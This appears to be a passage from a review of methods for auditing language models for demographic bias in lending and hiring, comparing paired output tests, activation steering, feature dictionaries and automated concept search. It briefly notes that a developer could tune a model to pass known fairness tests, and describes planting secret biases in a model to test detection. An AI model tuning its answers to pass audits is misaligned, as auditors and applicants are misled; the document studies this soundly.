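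Nobody had planned to test how the model treats people it assumes are native Russian speakers, and native language is closely related to national origin. But the team knew where to look because the model had already given strange replies, so the attribute was affecting behavior before they found it. The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. An auditor who reads that a model assumes its user is a recently divorced nurse should check whether the claim recurs at neighboring tokens before designing a test around it.

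*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its decoder first compresses the activations into a limited set of concepts, then uses those concepts to answer questions. In principle, an auditor could read the concepts without asking any questions.

### When an inference helps the user

Finding that a model infers an attribute doesn't settle whether it should. Choi and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Giving a user the euro exchange rate easily meets this test. Someone on a low income might like to see cheaper flights to Hawaii first, but would be unlikely to endorse being told falsely that there are no direct flights.

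Whether a model should use a user's attribute depends on the question. A pregnant user who asks about headache tablets would want the model to consider her pregnancy. If she asks what salary to request, she would not want it to lower the figure because she is pregnant. A paired test on pregnancy therefore has to cover both kinds of question, and a difference in the answers is a warning sign only for questions like the one about salary.

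## Lending and hiring models that pass output tests but still represent race

A bank that wants a language model to screen mortgage applications will probably run a paired test on race first. If White and Black applicants with the same finances get the same decisions, the bank may conclude that the model is fair. Several researchers who looked inside models that pass such tests report that the models still represent race, or personal traits that vary with it, and that changing the representation can change the decision.

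### The argument against relying on outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a model's outputs is not enough to audit it rigorously. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on guessing which ones matter. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't prove that there is none. A model may also pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on them without fixing the cause.

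Access to the internals could help on that last point. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be treating the two differently. But this test will rarely clear a model, because a language model that has just processed a name or a political statement almost always encodes it. Auditors will usually face a harder case, in which the activations encode the attribute but the outputs look equal.

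*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, mainly because such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It adds that the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This position is compatible with giving auditors access to a model's internals, since they can then run every output test as well. Developers may object that access to the internals could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model.

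### A mortgage model with equal approval rates

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested the case where a model's outputs are equal across groups. Both work at the Bank of England, but their preliminary draft doesn't represent the Bank's views. Most of their experiments used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model.

The experiment used 1,500 pairs of made-up mortgage applications. Each application listed a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, the loan as a share of the property's value, and a US county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 typically Black names or a list of 15 typically White ones. The model could only answer "approve" or "deny".

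The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed in just 22 pairs. It approved only the White-named applicant in 12 of these and only the Black-named applicant in 10. That split is consistent with chance (p = 0.83), and with so few disagreements, a true gap of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. The model's confidence in its decisions didn't differ by race either. It approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so it wasn't ignoring the applications.

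Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations. At each layer $l$ they took the activations at the last token, where the model forms its decision, subtracted those for the White-named application from those for the Black-named one, and averaged over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

The length of this difference vector grows from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 just before the last layer, then drops to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal and suppresses it only at the end. But they report that the vector is about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. The activations as a whole therefore grew between those layers roughly as fast as the racial difference did, so "amplifies" is too strong a word.

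### Steering at up to forty times the natural difference

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations of individual applications:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Here $d$ is +1 to push an application toward the Black average and −1 to push it toward the White average, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A strength of 1 adds the average difference that changing the name makes. The tested strengths ranged from 5 to 40.

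The researchers used 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 White-named and 31 Black-named applicants. Pushing the 32 approved White-named applications toward the Black average in layers 18 to 24, at a strength of 40, turned almost all of them into denials. The other three combinations (approved Black-named applications pushed toward the White average, and denied applications pushed either way) changed far fewer decisions.

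The paired test already shows what happens at strength 1, because changing the name shifts the activations by the natural amount in every layer. Of the 409 White-named applicants the model approved, it denied 12 under a Black name, or 3%, and nearly as many pairs went the other way. The steering result therefore shows that the decision changes if someone pushes the activations far enough along a direction in which the two groups differ slightly, but not that a real applicant's race affects the decision. The vector is about 1% of the size of the activations, so a strength of 40 adds a change about 40% as large as the activations, which is more than changing a name ever causes.

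A push of that size might also just disrupt the model. Nguyen and Tan (2025) saw this happen in a much smaller and older Gemma model in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. The model originally accepted 55% of college applicants and 64% of job applicants, but it rejected everybody in both tasks when they removed a random quarter of the dimensions at one layer. With a different prompt and layer, removing random dimensions raised acceptances by 23 points. Damage unrelated to race can therefore cause large shifts toward "no" or "yes".

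Simple damage doesn't fully explain the mortgage result, because a push of the same size in the opposite direction left most of the Black-named approvals standing. Tripathy and Buckmann take this contrast as evidence of one-sided bias, arguing that a model that treated race symmetrically would flip both groups' approvals about equally often. But if a direction lowers the chance of approval, its reverse should raise it, so approvals should survive the reverse push. More surprisingly, the reverse push turned few denials of Black-named applicants into approvals, possibly because the approvals were close calls and the denials were not. A count of flipped decisions doesn't measure how close each one was to the approval threshold.

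The experiment came out differently in the two other models they tried, both of which also passed the paired test:

| Model | What steering changed |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Mostly approvals of White-named applicants, in the middle layers |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mostly decisions on Black-named applicants, in later layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing reliably |

In Llama, "approve" and "deny" together had a probability below 50% at the layers where steering had an effect, so the model was mostly no longer answering the question. The reversal in Qwen would be surprising if the vectors captured a prejudice against Black borrowers that models absorb from their training text, because both models should then react in the same direction. If the vectors had no stable relation to creditworthiness, about half of all models should go each way. Two models are too few to decide between these explanations.

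Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test. They computed difference vectors from pairs in which both names were White or both were Black, and these vectors flipped far fewer decisions. But they were also much shorter, and a shorter vector applied at the same strength changes the model's activations less, whatever it represents. The draft reports no test in which the placebo vectors were scaled to the length of the racial one. The placebo test also can't separate race from other things that may differ on average between the two lists of names, such as how common the names are or what social class they suggest.

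Vector length also complicates their test of the late layers. Steering there had little effect, so they took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of 10. They infer that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision. That may be true, but the layer 46 vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so adding it at a strength of 10 changes the model's activations more than adding layer 24's vector at the same strength.

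They also found that changing the prompt or lightly retraining the model could bring out a bias against applicants with Black-sounding names, so a model that passes a bias test in one configuration may fail it in another.

### The search that found no race feature

Gemma-3-12B is also a good test of feature inventories because *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for it. Tripathy and Buckmann used dictionaries of about 16,000 features at four layers. For each feature, they ran a regression to see how much its strength differed between Black-named and White-named applications, controlling for the applicants' finances and county. The features that differed most had no recognizable connection to race.

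They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that 16,000 features may be too few. The second explanation is easy to check because Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries with about 262,000 features. But dictionary size can't be the full explanation, since Ahsan and Wallace found a clear feature for Black identity in hospital notes using 16,000-feature dictionaries for older Gemma models. Those notes sometimes stated the patient's race and often contained other cues, whereas a mortgage application offers only one name as a cue.

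A third explanation is that the dictionary may have missed the difference because it is so small. A dictionary's reconstruction of the activations is usually off by far more than 1%, so it could lose a 1% difference without doing noticeably worse in training. The feature descriptions may also be wrong, as when a feature for heart surgery was labeled as being about vehicle repairs.

Tripathy and Buckmann knew they were looking for race and had 1,500 perfectly matched pairs, but they still found no feature for it. An auditor searching a feature inventory with no attribute in mind and a messier set of applications would have had even less chance of finding one. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that an audit based only on dictionary features could be falsely reassuring.

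### A direction for competence

Lenders and employers care much less about race than about whether a person can repay a loan or do a job. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) therefore started with the model's estimate of a person's expertise and examined what changes it.

They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another for novices. The average activations for the first set minus those for the second gave them a direction $e$. The expertise score of a prompt is how far its activations $h$ at the last token extend in that direction:

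$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

They then took 2,000 work questions, 100 for each of 20 professions, and added a few words about the user, for example "For reference, I'm a woman". They calculated each answer's reading level from its sentence length, word length and number of uncommon words. They assumed that a model writes more complex answers for users it represents as experts. Steering supports this, since pushing the activations toward $e$ made the answers harder to read and pushing them away made the answers easier. As expected, the score also rises when the user has a relevant profession and is higher for adults than for children.

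According to the main text, the score also varies with gender, race and income, while reading levels barely change with gender or race. Gemma-2-2B gives White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gives high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, which doesn't match the familiar stereotype.

The captions of the study's figures make these results look weaker. The main figure's caption reports no significant differences by gender or race, and it doesn't limit that statement to reading levels. According to the text, the differences shrink once the user states a profession, but the caption notes that they often grow in Gemma-2-9B. Another caption reports a small but consistent difference in reading level in favor of Asian users, so the outputs weren't entirely even. The bias is clearest for income. The models wrote more complex answers for users who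 said they had a high income, but an ordinary paired test would have caught that.

There is also no comparison with harmless descriptions. Changing the last words of a prompt always shifts the activations a little, so it would help to know how much the score moves between "I'm left-handed" and "I'm right-handed".

The hiring test used 111 résumés for an IT job, each in four versions with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Steering along $e$ had a large effect in Gemma-2-2B, where it raised the share of candidates hired from 50% to 75% in one direction and lowered it to 25% in the other. Without steering, the hiring rates hardly differed by group:

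| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.8% (Black women) | 50.5% (Black men) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.6% (White women) | 80.2% (White men) |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.6% (Black men) | 95.5% (all others) |

The largest of these gaps is four résumés. In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals behind hiring differ by group even though the decisions don't. Their appendix contradicts this, reporting no significant group differences in either the expertise scores or a second direction built specifically for hiring. So the hiring test doesn't show a bias that the model represents internally without expressing it in its decisions. It could also have missed a bias in the decisions, because the margin of error on Gemma-2-2B's rates is about nine percentage points either way, and the gap that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5 was only about two.

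The competence direction might be more useful for attributes that nobody has listed. An auditor could attach several hundred self-descriptions to the same question ("I care for my father", "I live with my parents", "I grew up in Cornwall") and rank them by how much each lowers the expertise score. This would take little compute because the model wouldn't have to write any answers. The auditor could then run paired tests on the descriptions that lower the score most. Somebody would still have to write the descriptions, but they could include many more than a normal audit can test.

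### An audit based on steering

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned steering into a complete audit procedure. They note that Casper and colleagues argued for access to model internals but didn't supply a concrete method. Theirs has six steps, which they illustrate with a bank that uses a model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks:

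1. The auditor establishes how the bank uses the model, what goes in and what comes out.
2. The auditor sets a requirement, in this case that the rating must not depend on gender.
3. The auditor writes test applications that resemble real ones and leaves the applicant's gender unstated.
4. The auditor extracts a steering vector for gender from a separate collection of texts.
5. The model rates every application several times, while the auditor varies the gender signal inside it from masculine to feminine.
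6. The auditor calculates how much the ratings change on average and compares the result with a threshold.

In step 5, the activations $h$ of an application become

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\hat{v}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The number $\rho$ measures how far the application already leans toward masculine or feminine, and subtracting $\rho\,\hat{v}$ moves it to a neutral point. From there, $\lambda$ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's ratings at these values. A score of −5 means that the predicted chance of bad credit falls by five percentage points when $\lambda$ rises by 1.

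The procedure avoids the worst problem of the mortgage study because it limits the size of the push. Cyberey and colleagues scale the vector so that $\lambda$ covers the range of gender signals the model shows on a set of validation texts. That range may still be too wide for a loan application, since ChatGPT wrote those texts to reflect gender stereotypes. The researchers acknowledge that their scaling data may not represent the inputs of a real audit.

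The experiments covered four simulated decisions, using general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a few models specialized in law, finance or medicine. For university admissions and medical exam questions, steering and the usual paired test both found little bias, mostly below one percentage point. It is reassuring that steering did not report substantial bias in every task. The results of the two tests differed more for credit scoring and a criminal trial.

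#### Credit scoring

The credit task used 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset. The table gives the effect of being female on the predicted chance of bad credit, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model favors women.

| Model | Steering score | Gender stated in the profile | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
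| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 |

Llama would have passed a paired test that changed only the stated gender, with a gap of less than one point. The steering score suggested a much larger dependence on gender, and Cyberey and colleagues checked it by replacing the stated gender with first names. The gap grew to 4.26 points with names used almost only by women or almost only by men. In Fin-Llama3, a finance model, the result with names was the reverse of the first paired test's and matched the steering result. In Qwen, steering detected no more dependence on gender than the stated-gender test did.

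This is the best evidence in the three studies that examining a model's internals can reveal a bias that an output test missed. But the first paired test missed Llama's bias because it used a weak cue. The test with names is also a black-box test, so an auditor with no access to the model's internals could have found the bias by trying names. Cyberey and colleagues reply, correctly, that nobody can try every cue that might suggest gender. An auditor can at least use steering to judge when to keep looking.

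The table's columns aren't quite comparable, because the steering score covers half the distance from masculine to feminine, while the other two columns compare women with men directly. The gap for names also depends heavily on which names are used. Including names that are only about 90% female or male shrank Llama's gap from 4.26 points to 1.26.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering gender affected how the model used other information, such as an applicant's credit history. If it did, a change in the rating would be hard to attribute to gender alone. They calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each of the other variables explained, with and without steering. For the most important variables, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. Of the three methods, steering therefore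 had the smallest side effects on these variables.

#### The criminal trial

In the trial task, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a single utterance in either African American or mainstream White English. The table gives the conviction rate for Black defendants minus the rate for White defendants, in percentage points. The two steering columns use vectors from different collections of texts, one based on dialect and the other on people writing as members of their own or another race.

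| Model | Dialect of the utterance | Race stated | Steering (dialect texts) | Steering (identity texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasize that the two vectors always give the same direction of bias, while results from the paired tests vary. But the size of the bias can depend on the vector. Saul-7B, a legal model, scores 20 points with one and 5 with the other. On the admissions task, even the direction differed for Llama, with one vector showing a preference for Black applicants and the other for White applicants, though both effects were tiny.

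The bigger problem is that in all four models, steering toward Black raised convictions, whereas stating that the defendant is Black lowered them. Training may have made the models lenient when a prompt names a race, and steering may bypass that leniency. Or the vectors may capture something other than race. Cyberey and colleagues noticed that the models often assign a sentence in dialect to a different group from its label, and think this probably explains the conflict between the two paired tests. They confirmed the steering results for gender and credit with further output tests, but not the result for convictions. Until someone does, an auditor shouldn't conclude from steering that these models are harsher on Black defendants.

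### Whether an unexpressed association is harmful

All three studies looked for race and gender, which were specified in advance. They can therefore show whether a model's internals reveal something its outputs don't, but they did not find a new kind of discrimination.

Another objection is that an internal association harms nobody if it never leads to unequal outcomes. A loan officer who notices that an applicant has a typically Black name, but decides based only on the applicant's finances, has treated the applicant fairly. Cyberey and colleagues accept that a biased representation need not lead to unfair outcomes. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove representations of race at all, since these might serve legitimate purposes and removing them could make a model worse.

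The reply is convincing when the test closely matches how the bank will use the model. If the bank runs the same prompt on similar applications, the test is good evidence that the model will treat Black and White applicants alike, because decisions differed in 22 of 1,500 pairs and those differences were split almost evenly. Steering at 40 times the natural difference gives no reason to doubt that.

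Passing an output test is less convincing when the test differs from the real use. Nguyen and Tan report that some prompts they tried produced no racial bias, and that they deliberately chose prompts that did. With one of those, their Gemma model admitted 62% of White and 50% of Black college applicants with the same qualifications. An auditor who used another prompt might have passed the same model. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found hiring bias that appears only when the prompt includes realistic context. Banks often reword their prompts and add new instructions, and a model that represents race could treat applicants differently after such a change.

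An auditor can't rely on a steering vector to keep working when the prompt's format changes. Nguyen and Tan found the part of the activations that represented race in profiles written as running text, and averaging it across races cut their measure of bias by more than half. When they presented the same kind of profile as a bulleted list, the same intervention made the model reject nearly everyone. The auditor would have to extract the vector again for each format.

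Whatever its value as legal evidence, an unexpressed association can show auditors where to run more output tests, as the gender score did for Llama. Tripathy and Buckmann go further and propose that regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic difference vectors doesn't systematically change decisions. Such a rule would need to limit how strongly the vectors are added, because almost any model will change its decisions if the strength is high enough. A fairer version would test strengths close to 1 and compare the results with those of random vectors of the same length.

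## Finding unlisted biases from the outside

Many companies that screen applicants with a language model can't look inside it, because the developer only lets them send prompts and read the answers. They can still run paired tests, but somebody has to think of the attributes to test. A language model can also generate these attributes, so an auditor can test dozens that no person had listed.

### A pipeline that writes its own list

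Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search from start to finish. In a loan audit, their pipeline works like this:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes concepts that might sway a biased person. For each concept it writes one edit that strengthens it and one that weakens it.
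3. A second model applies the edits, which gives two versions of each application.
4. A third model rates a sample of the pairs. The concept stays in only if at least 75% of these pairs differ in little besides that concept.
5. The model under audit reasons about each version and then approves or rejects it.
6. A statistical test checks whether the concept changes decisions more than luck would.

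Unlike HypotheSAEs, which starts from the decisions, this method has a model propose concepts without showing it any decisions, so the concepts are guesses. But each one goes directly into a paired test.

### Telling a bias from luck

The pipeline uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two versions got different answers. Suppose an auditor tests whether a lender's model prefers good grammar by submitting 200 applications twice, once in flawless English and once with mistakes. In 180 pairs, both versions get the same answer. The model approves only the flawless version in 16 pairs and only the version with mistakes in 4. The approval rate is 6 percentage points higher for flawless English (12 of 200).

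If grammar made no difference, each of the 20 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 20 tosses come out at least as lopsided as 16 to 4. With $b$ for the larger count and $c$ for the smaller,

$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

which gives 0.012 here. For a single attribute chosen in advance, that would normally count as significant, since the usual cutoff is 0.05.

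An auditor who tests 100 concepts can't use that cutoff, because about five concepts would pass it by luck even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of concepts:

$$\alpha' = \frac{0.05}{100} = 0.0005$$

The stricter test keeps the chance of even one false alarm among the 100 at 5% or less, and the grammar result fails it. If the auditor doubled the sample and the counts doubled to 32 and 8, p would fall to 0.0002 and the result would pass.

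A broad search is therefore less sensitive than a narrow one. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 concepts on the older model Gemma-2-9B, presenting loan applicants as African American raised the approval rate by 1.8 percentage points (p = 0.002). That result would be significant in a test of race alone, but it misses the cutoff of 0.00018 for 281 concepts. In the main experiments, the researchers estimate that 1,000 to 2,000 pairs are enough to reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 points.

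To save money, the pipeline starts with 200 applications per concept and doubles the sample in each round. It drops concepts that have almost no chance of passing. In early rounds it accepts only overwhelming evidence, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a concept to pass by luck.

### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student (1,500 synthetic applications). They reported 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. Six of these involve attributes that a standard fairness audit would probably leave out:

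| What the model favored | Task | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency in Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B 4.0 |
| Flawless English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.4, Gemma 3 12B 3.3 |

The other 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all of them favor women or minorities. So a search without a fixed list mostly found biases in the categories people already test. This is partly because the proposing model was instructed to imagine a biased human and pay special attention to factors such as protected attributes.

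On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants with a majority religion. It mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. An auditor who checked only for harm to religious minorities would have missed this effect.

Only 35 of the 52 biases (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, even though all 52 had already passed a much stricter test. The cause is probably the interval formula, which assumes two separate groups of people. Here both versions come from the same applicant, and ignoring that pairing makes the intervals too wide. The published interval for the religion effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while one that matches its p-value would run from about 2.2 to 5.2.

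Spanish could matter to a model as a skill or as a sign of Hispanic background. To find out which, the researchers compared four languages in four other models, using 200 résumés each. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German never added more than 2.0. Mandarin added 5.5 points in one model and much less in the others. The researchers think this points to an ethnic or cultural component. That is plausible but far from established, because 5 points in 200 pairs is only ten résumés and none of the effects passed the correction. In Gemma 3 12B, Spanish added 5 points in this sample but only 0.7 to 2.6 points in three runs on all 1,336 résumés.

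The preference for a formal tone fits Shan and Mueller's idea that models treat formal language as a sign of competence, but the preference didn't appear in hiring. The edits may have changed more than the tone. In the published excerpts from one pair, the casual applicant wants to "just relax", while the formal one wants a vacation with family.

The project cost $5,043, or about $97 per bias. The $97 figure counts several versions of the same attribute as separate biases, including six for gender in hiring. The costs per task and per model are more useful to an auditor. Preparing the test pairs for one task cost about $450, and running one model on them cost another $175 on average.

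### What the pipeline can miss

The pipeline can't find a bias that the proposing model doesn't think of. Arcuschin and colleagues tested how well it detects biases by secretly instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor or reject applicants based on 20 concepts, testing each concept in both directions. The pipeline caught 34 of the 40 planted biases. But all 20 concepts came from the pipeline's own proposals, so the test doesn't measure how often the proposing model overlooks a bias.

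The small sample makes this more likely. If 1% of applicants mention some detail and the 30 applications are drawn at random, there is only a 26% chance that any of them includes it. The proposing model may suggest common prejudices without an example in the sample, but it is less likely to suggest lacrosse, which the real résumé screener mentioned earlier had learned to reward.

Some attributes are also hard to edit without changing others. The quality check removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. It removed age because the edit that made an applicant look older also added twenty years of work experience, and school prestige because replacing Harvard with a community college often also changed the degree. The year spent caring for a parent, in the invented hiring example, might fail for a similar reason, since removing it either leaves a gap in the résumé or adds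 a year of work.

A single run doesn't give a complete list of biases. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the pipeline found a gender bias every time, preferences for good English and a formal tone four times, and a preference for ethnic minorities twice.

A fairness auditor should also switch off the filter that discards any concept a model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant responses. Arcuschin and colleagues used it because they wanted biases that models don't admit to, but it removed some of the largest effects. Good English raised interview rates by 21.5 points in one hiring test, and an address in the job's city instead of a distant country raised them by 20. Employers may have good reasons for both preferences, but an auditor would want to know about them. The filter also explains why the pipeline reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, since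 Grok often commented openly on applicants' likely race.

### Adding a company to the prompt

An automated search, like any paired test, gives results only for the prompt the auditor used. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models résumés for IT jobs, with names and pronouns that signaled a Black or White man or woman. In a simple hiring test, four open models showed race gaps of about 2 points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

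The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, in favor of Black candidates and women, even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In Mistral Small 24B, the race gap rose from 2 to 11 points. In three commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's culture text, which suggests that this language didn't cause them. The race gap disappeared when the researchers asked those models to reason briefly before answering, but it returned when they added the instruction to be highly selective. None of the models' explanations mentioned race or gender.

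An auditor who wants to know how an employer's system behaves should therefore test the employer's actual prompt, with the company text included.

Karvonen and Marks also explored whether a model's features could predict a bias before it appears. In models that looked fair in the simple test, they ranked dictionary features by how much they were estimated to affect the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features near the top tended to show larger gaps once the prompt became realistic. This is close to what an auditor would want from a feature inventory. However, the researchers drew no firm conclusion, because they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

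### College names as a proxy for race

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signaled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signaled a White one. The two groups of colleges were in the same two cities and had roughly similar academic standing. When the prompt included Meta's company text, models favored the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

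This output test alone doesn't establish that race was the reason. A college's name also indicates its prestige and academic focus, so the models may have favored Howard's alumni for a reason unrelated to race.

The researchers therefore changed how the open models represented race. They computed a race direction from an entirely separate set of synthetic texts, in which names and explicit statements signaled race and colleges played no part. In simplified notation, they then replaced the activations $v$ of each token in each layer with

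$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $u$ is the race direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the average positions of the Black and White groups along it. This puts every candidate at the same point in the race direction and leaves the other directions alone. It is also a much gentler change than the steering in the mortgage study.

In this test and another with realistic prompts, race gaps had reached 7.6 points, and neutralizing the direction reduced them to below 2.5 in most cases. This suggests the models were probably treating the college as a sign of race. If they had preferred Howard for its computer science courses, removing a direction learned from other texts about race should have made little difference. An output test can show that a college name changes decisions, but this experiment also gives evidence of why.

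Two further checks would strengthen the evidence. The first is to neutralize race alone, because the published formula also neutralizes gender and Morehouse is a men's college. Gender is unlikely to explain the models' preference for Morehouse, though, since these models favored women. The second is to test whether the same change shrinks gaps unrelated to race, such as one between two mostly White colleges of different rank. Karvonen and Marks don't report this. If those gaps also shrink, the method might be weakening the model's response to colleges in general.

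An auditor without access to the internals could state the same race on both résumés. If a college matters only as a sign of race, the gap between Howard and Georgetown should then disappear. But naming a race can change a model's behavior in other ways, as it did in the simulated criminal trial.

### The Dutch student-finance checks

An auditor with records of real decisions can look for badly treated groups without editing any applications. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple algorithm to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. The algorithm scored each student on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then decided whom to investigate.

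Suspicion of discrimination came from court cases. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that journalists had spoken to 32 lawyers about 376 cases, 97% of which involved students with ethnic minority roots.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on students' origins. Their clustering tool starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly takes the group in which the risk ratings vary most and splits it according to the students' characteristics. They used 80% of the records of 214,599 students from 2014 to form the clusters and the other 20% to test whether the ratings differed between them. They also applied the Bonferroni correction. The tool found three clusters:

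| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Holstege and colleagues added the last column after the clustering, using group totals from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. They had no information on the origin of individual students.

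A more direct analysis of the same kind of statistics confirmed the discrimination. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, the nonprofit behind the clustering tool, covers more than 300,000 grant recipients. DUO's algorithm rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. They were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse of the grant.

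The clustering revealed less than the table suggests, because DUO's algorithm calculated its scores from the same three characteristics that the tool used to form the clusters. The clusters were therefore almost bound to have different scores. Anyone who read the scoring rules could have seen that vocational students living near their parents got high ones. Neither the rules nor the clusters showed the link to origin, which became visible only through the national statistics. By the estimates in the table, the third cluster contained only about a third of the students with a non-European background, and 59% of its members did not have one.

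The tool also examined only the algorithm's ratings, so it could not detect that staff made the disparity much larger. Holstege and colleagues describe their method as a starting point for experts, which seems right, because it would have given an investigator a specific group to ask about. The investigator would then have needed to find out who was in it.

A search of the algorithm's internals would have done no better. The scoring rule uses only education, age and distance, so it has no representation of migration background to find or steer.

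The Dutch government has since accepted liability. According to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, the government is offering €2,000 to about 10,000 students who had to pay fines or return grant money, and €500 to another 12,000 who received home visits but faced no financial consequences.

### Choosing between the two kinds of search

| | Black-box search | White-box search |
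|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Prompts and answers, or records of decisions | The model's activations, and the ability to change them for steering |
| Cost | About $5,000 for seven models on three tasks with the automated pipeline; clustering needs only a table of decisions | Little for a probe on a known attribute; over $90,000 to describe a million features |
| What it can discover | Attributes that a language model proposes, or groups that stand out in the records | Attributes the model encodes, including some that haven't yet affected a decision |
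| What it can prove | An edit to the application changes decisions under the tested prompt; records alone show only that outcomes differ | Changing a representation changes decisions, which can help identify what a proxy stands for |
| Main blind spots | Attributes nobody proposes or can edit cleanly | Attributes the dictionary loses or describes wrongly |

For most auditors, the black-box search is the better place to start. It works on commercial models whose activations aren't public, and a positive result is direct evidence about the model's decisions. It has also found unlisted attributes that change loan and hiring decisions, while the feature search in the mortgage study failed to find race. However, the two methods were tested on different tasks, and Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare their pipeline with a feature search on the same decisions.

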